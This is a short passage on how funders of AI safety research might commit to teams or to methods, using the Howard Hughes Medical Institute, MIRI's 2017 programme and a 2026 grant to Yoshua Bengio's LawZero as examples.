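A funder can limit the damage by promising money to a team and leaving it free to change its methods. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did this by supporting people rather than projects. If MIRI had had such a promise for its 2017 research programme, its researchers could have dropped the failing approach and kept their salaries while they looked for a better one.

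A funder can instead commit to a method. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to CAD $300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to develop an AI system without goals of its own. LawZero (2026) describes the money as a sign of confidence in this approach, which it calls Scientist AI. If the approach failed early, funding tied to the method would continue to support it, while funding tied to the team would let the researchers try something else.

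A promise to fund a team may not keep slow research going, because the researchers may shorten their timelines too and use the money for faster work. That might be the right decision, but a funder that specifically wants agent foundations to continue would have to restrict the money to that subject, while leaving researchers free to choose their methods within it. It would then accept the risk that the whole subject is a mistake, so it has reason to keep the commitment small.
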